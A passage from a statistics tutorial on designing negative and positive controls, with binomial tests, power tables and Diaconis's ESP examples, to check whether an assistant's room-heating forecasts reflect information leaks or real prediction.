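where $Z_i$ is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. In an example from Diaconis and Graham, someone guesses the colours of ten red and ten black cards with feedback and gets 14 right. Treating these as 20 coin flips gives a probability of 5.8% for a score that high. But the probabilities of the guesses add up to 11.05, not 10, so the excess is 2.95, or about 1.3 standard deviations, which is unremarkable.

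Skill scoring uses the guesses the person actually made. Comparing the score with the best possible strategy instead would set the baseline at 12.30, which would be unfair to a guesser who had some ability but didn't count the cards well.

### Planning the analysis

Before the first control day, the researcher should write down the number of draws, what counts as preparing a room, and which hit counts they will accept.

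A loose definition of a hit can raise the chance level a good deal. In 1972, Diaconis, a statistician and professional magician, watched a performer known as B.D. at Harvard. B.D. had onlookers turn over two shuffled packs side by side until one of two cards they had named appeared. He then called out "fourteen", and the matching card lay fourteen cards further down in the other pack. Several other coincidences would also have impressed the audience, and Diaconis put the probability of at least one of them at more than one in eight. Similarly, if the assistant heats room 1 and puts the water in room 3, and the scorer may count a match with either room, the chance level for that day is 50%.

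A sensible rule is to count the first room where the heating comes on. If the assistant prepares no room, the researcher can exclude the day, as long as the program decides this before the draw. Nothing known then can be connected with the outcome, so the exclusion can't favour hits or misses.

Suppose the assistant gets 36 hits in 100 draws. The exact binomial test adds up the probabilities of 36 hits, 37 hits and so on:

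$$\sum_{j=36}^{100}\binom{100}{j}\left(\tfrac14\right)^j\left(\tfrac34\right)^{100-j}\approx0.0094.$$

Chance would produce a score this high a little less than once in 100 tests. The score is also outside the range of 17 to 33 that the researcher wrote down at the start, so they should look for a fault. The calculation is valid regardless of the assistant's habits or how many earlier rooms it has seen, because each draw is new.

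The 100 in the formula is the number of draws. If five assistants guess the same 100 rooms, there are still only 100 draws. Treating the 500 guesses as independent would repeat the mistake of the Zenith broadcasts. Giving each assistant its own draw every day avoids this and takes no extra work.

The number of draws determines how small a fault the control can detect. In the table below, the number of hits falls outside the accepted range by chance at most 5% of the time. The last two columns give the smallest true hit rate at which the number of hits would exceed the range in 80% of tests.

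| Draws | Accepted hits | Hit rate detected | Excess over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 to 33 | 38% | 13 points |
| 250 | 49 to 76 | 33% | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 223 to 277 | 29% | 4 points |

If a serious leak raised the hit rate by five percentage points, a control with 100 draws would still pass nearly four times in five. A researcher who wants to report that an assistant beats chance by five points on ordinary days therefore needs closer to 1,000 control draws than 100. When a program makes the draws, most of the cost is in running the assistant.

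### An event that can be predicted

A hit rate of 25% on control days can also mean that the test doesn't work. For example, the heating log might always be a day late, or the assistant might ignore visitors and heat a room on a timer. In either case, the test would find no prediction anywhere.

A positive control is an event that the assistant should be able to predict, so failure to predict it reveals a fault. The researcher can draw a room in the usual way, then write it in the assistant's calendar before the assistant starts work, keeping everything else the same. If the test works and the assistant reads its calendar, the hit rate should be close to 100%.

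A weaker clue makes a more demanding check. Suppose the program draws the room early and enters it in the calendar on a random one day in five. An assistant that uses the entry when there is one, and is right a quarter of the time otherwise, will have a hit rate of

$$0.2+0.8\times0.25=40\%.$$

Over 100 days, this should raise the number of hits above 33 about nine times out of ten. If it doesn't, the test is less sensitive than the table suggests, and a normal result on the negative control is weaker evidence than it seems. These days need their own column in the records, because mixing them with the negative controls would create the leak that those controls are meant to detect.

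### Faults that a random draw can't cure

A random outcome can still leak. The program might save the room to a shared folder, or the visitor might telephone to ask where room 2 is. Drawing late prevents these leaks only if the assistant has finished. If it can still turn on a different radiator after noon, it can check the beacon and switch. A program should therefore lock the record before the draw, and the assistant should have no access to the machine that makes it.

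Statistical analysis can't correct for such a leak. Diaconis shows that skill scoring can handle an ESP experiment in which the sender's behaviour gave away whether the last guess was right, because the effect of that information can be calculated. But Diaconis writes that no analysis can save the data if the sender may have given away the cards themselves.

Even when the outcome is random, scoring can go wrong if the scorer knows where the visitor went. The best remedy is to have a program do the scoring with a rule the researcher wrote beforehand. If a person has to judge, they should name the prepared room from the record alone, before learning the outcome.

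The hardest fault to avoid is making control days too different from ordinary ones. If the message on control days reads "a visitor will go to a randomly chosen room", the assistant may heat the nearest room because a random choice can't be predicted, and never open the calendar that leaks information on other days.

A better control starts with the complete material for an ordinary day, including the guest, the calendar and the hints about who likes the view, and changes only how the room is chosen. The assistant will then make a real forecast from clues that have no bearing on the outcome. This works as long as control days are fairly rare. If they are common and the assistant sees where the visitors go, it may learn to distrust the clues, which would make its forecasts less accurate on ordinary days too.
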